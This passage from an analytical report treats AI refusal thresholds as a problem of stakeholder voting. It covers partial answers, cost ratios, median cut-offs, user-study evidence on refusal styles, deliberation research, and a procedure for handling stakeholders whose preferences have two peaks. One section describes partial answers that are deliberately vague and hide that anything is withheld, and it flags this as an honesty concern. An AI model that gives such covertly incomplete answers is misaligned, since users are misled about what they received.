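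The next table uses *u* = 0.4 and *h* = 0.1 for the original panel.

| Panel member | Partial answer from | Refusal from | Response to the toxin question (0.03) |
|---|---|---|---|
| App developer | 0.10 | 0.60 | Answer |
| Teachers' group | 0.047 | 0.40 | Answer |
| Civil-liberties group | 0.023 | 0.24 | Partial answer |
| Health agency | 0.0045 | 0.057 | Partial answer |
| Biosecurity group | 0.0004 | 0.006 | Refuse |

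If everyone accepts the same *u* and *h*, both cut-offs depend only on *r*, so the scale still has one dimension. The median ratio of 19 sets both cut-offs, and the toxin question gets a partial answer. If members disagree about *u* or *h*, each can report two cut-offs and the panel can take the median of each. The median cut-off for partial answers can't exceed the one for refusals, because every member sets the first no higher than the second. With an odd number of members, the result is also efficient because there are only two dimensions.

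Adding a third response can create second peaks as well as remove them. Suppose the parents' group thinks a partial answer does 80% of the harm of a full answer and is half as bad for honest users as a refusal. These shares add up to 1.3. With a ratio of 19, the group would consider a partial answer the worst of the three responses for any request scoring between about 0.03 and 0.12. The developer should therefore ask members for their views on *u* and *h* before adding partial answers.

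The experiment by Zheng and colleagues provides some evidence about *u*. Each of the 480 participants used four chatbots, covering offensive language, dangerous or sensitive topics, false information and privacy. They asked each chatbot two questions, one while playing someone with a harmless motive and one while playing someone with a malicious motive. The language model GPT-4o had written the replies in advance in five styles: a flat refusal, a refusal with a reason, a redirection to a safer topic, a partial answer and a full answer. Participants rated each reply on seven-point scales.

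The motive that participants were playing had almost no effect on their ratings, which depended most on whether the reply matched their expectations. Refusals with a reason and redirections scored between flat refusals and partial answers. Refusals with a reason scored slightly higher than redirections, especially on transparency. Partial answers lowered the positive measures less than half as much as flat refusals did, so a value of *u* below 0.5 seems plausible. But dissatisfaction is only part of the harm from a mistaken refusal. For example, a nurse who needs an exact dose may find a polite but general answer no more useful than a refusal.

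The experiment can't provide a value for *h*, because the researchers made sure that no reply contained harmful content. The participants were also all in the United States, saw only single replies, and may not have stayed in character.

Partial answers also raise a concern about honesty. Zheng and colleagues define a partial answer as one that is deliberately vague but seems cooperative, and that doesn't say the model is holding anything back. Redirection, which openly declines the request, scored worse, so partial answers may have done better partly because users didn't realise the model had refused them. A developer could have the model say openly that it has left out details, but the experiment didn't test this kind of partial answer, and users might like it less.

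Developers would probably have to train models to give partial answers. In the same paper, nine language models gave them less often than other kinds of refusal. Six reward models, which score replies during training, often ranked partial answers as the worst kind of refusal.

### Discussion before the vote

People sometimes have preferences with two peaks because they have not thought about the alternatives in the same terms as everyone else. Grossi cites List, Luskin, Fishkin and McLean (2013) as evidence that discussion sometimes makes preferences single-peaked. Panel members who agree on what they are arguing about are more likely to order the options along the same scale, even if they still want different things.

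More recent evidence about AI deals with how far apart people's opinions are, which is a different question. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) used four earlier US deliberative polls, in which randomly chosen people read balanced material, talked in small groups and questioned experts. One was Meta's 2023 forum on AI chatbots, where 393 US participants discussed questions such as how flexible a chatbot's responses should be. Across the polls, the standard deviation of opinions fell by about 0.13 points on a scale from 0 to 10, and the average gap between Democrats and Republicans fell by 0.31.

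Hewitt and colleagues then had 4,088 people talk to one of six AI models, most of them about the same proposals and the rest about travel. Average opinions tended to move in the same direction as in the polls, but the spread of opinions rose slightly, by about 0.1 points, which wasn't clearly different from the increase in the control group. Talking to a chatbot may inform panel members, but there is no sign that it brings their opinions closer together as group discussion does.

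The changes in the polls were small, and a narrower spread doesn't show that fewer people have preferences with two peaks. A developer could find out more by having panel members rank the five test thresholds before and after their discussion.

Discussion takes time, and it also shows members what the others want. The civil-liberties group could misreport safely because it had that knowledge. The panel should therefore discuss the evidence and which requests are harmful, but keep members' preferred thresholds out of the conversation as far as possible.

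### A decision procedure

The developer can choose among these remedies by counting how many stakeholders have rankings with more than one peak.

1. Ask each stakeholder to rank five thresholds in each category, and repeat any comparison that produced a second peak.
2. Ask those who still have two peaks why. If their cost ratio varies by subject, split the category. If it depends on who is asking, use verified access or age groups. If they would accept a general answer, add partial answers. If they think the classifier misorders requests, check the labels.
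3. Hold a discussion of the evidence and the labels, then repeat the test.
4. Count the remaining stakeholders with two peaks, and collect everyone's cost ratios. If there are *m* of them, look *m* places to either side of the median. Changing *m* reports can't move a median further than that, so the honest median must lie in this range even if all *m* misreported.
5. If the whole range leads to acceptable decisions, adopt the median. If not, and most of the disagreement is between two policies, hold a two-option vote. Otherwise, keep the existing threshold and work on the category's definition.

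In a large consultation with ratios spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from 1 to 1,000, the median is about 32. If 5% of people have two peaks, the honest median lies between about 22 and 45. If 20% do, it lies between about 8 and 126. As a rule of thumb, a developer could adopt the median when fewer than 5% of people have two peaks, try the other remedies first between 5% and 20%, and avoid the median above 20%.

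Because the test helps decide which rule applies, members could hide or invent a second peak to influence the choice. In a large consultation, the developer can run the test on a separate random sample whose ratios it won't count. A small panel has no spare members, so the developer should at least publish the cut-offs before the test. It will also have to look into each case. On a panel of five, one member with two peaks is 20% of the members, and with the original panel's ratios the range would run from 9 to 99.
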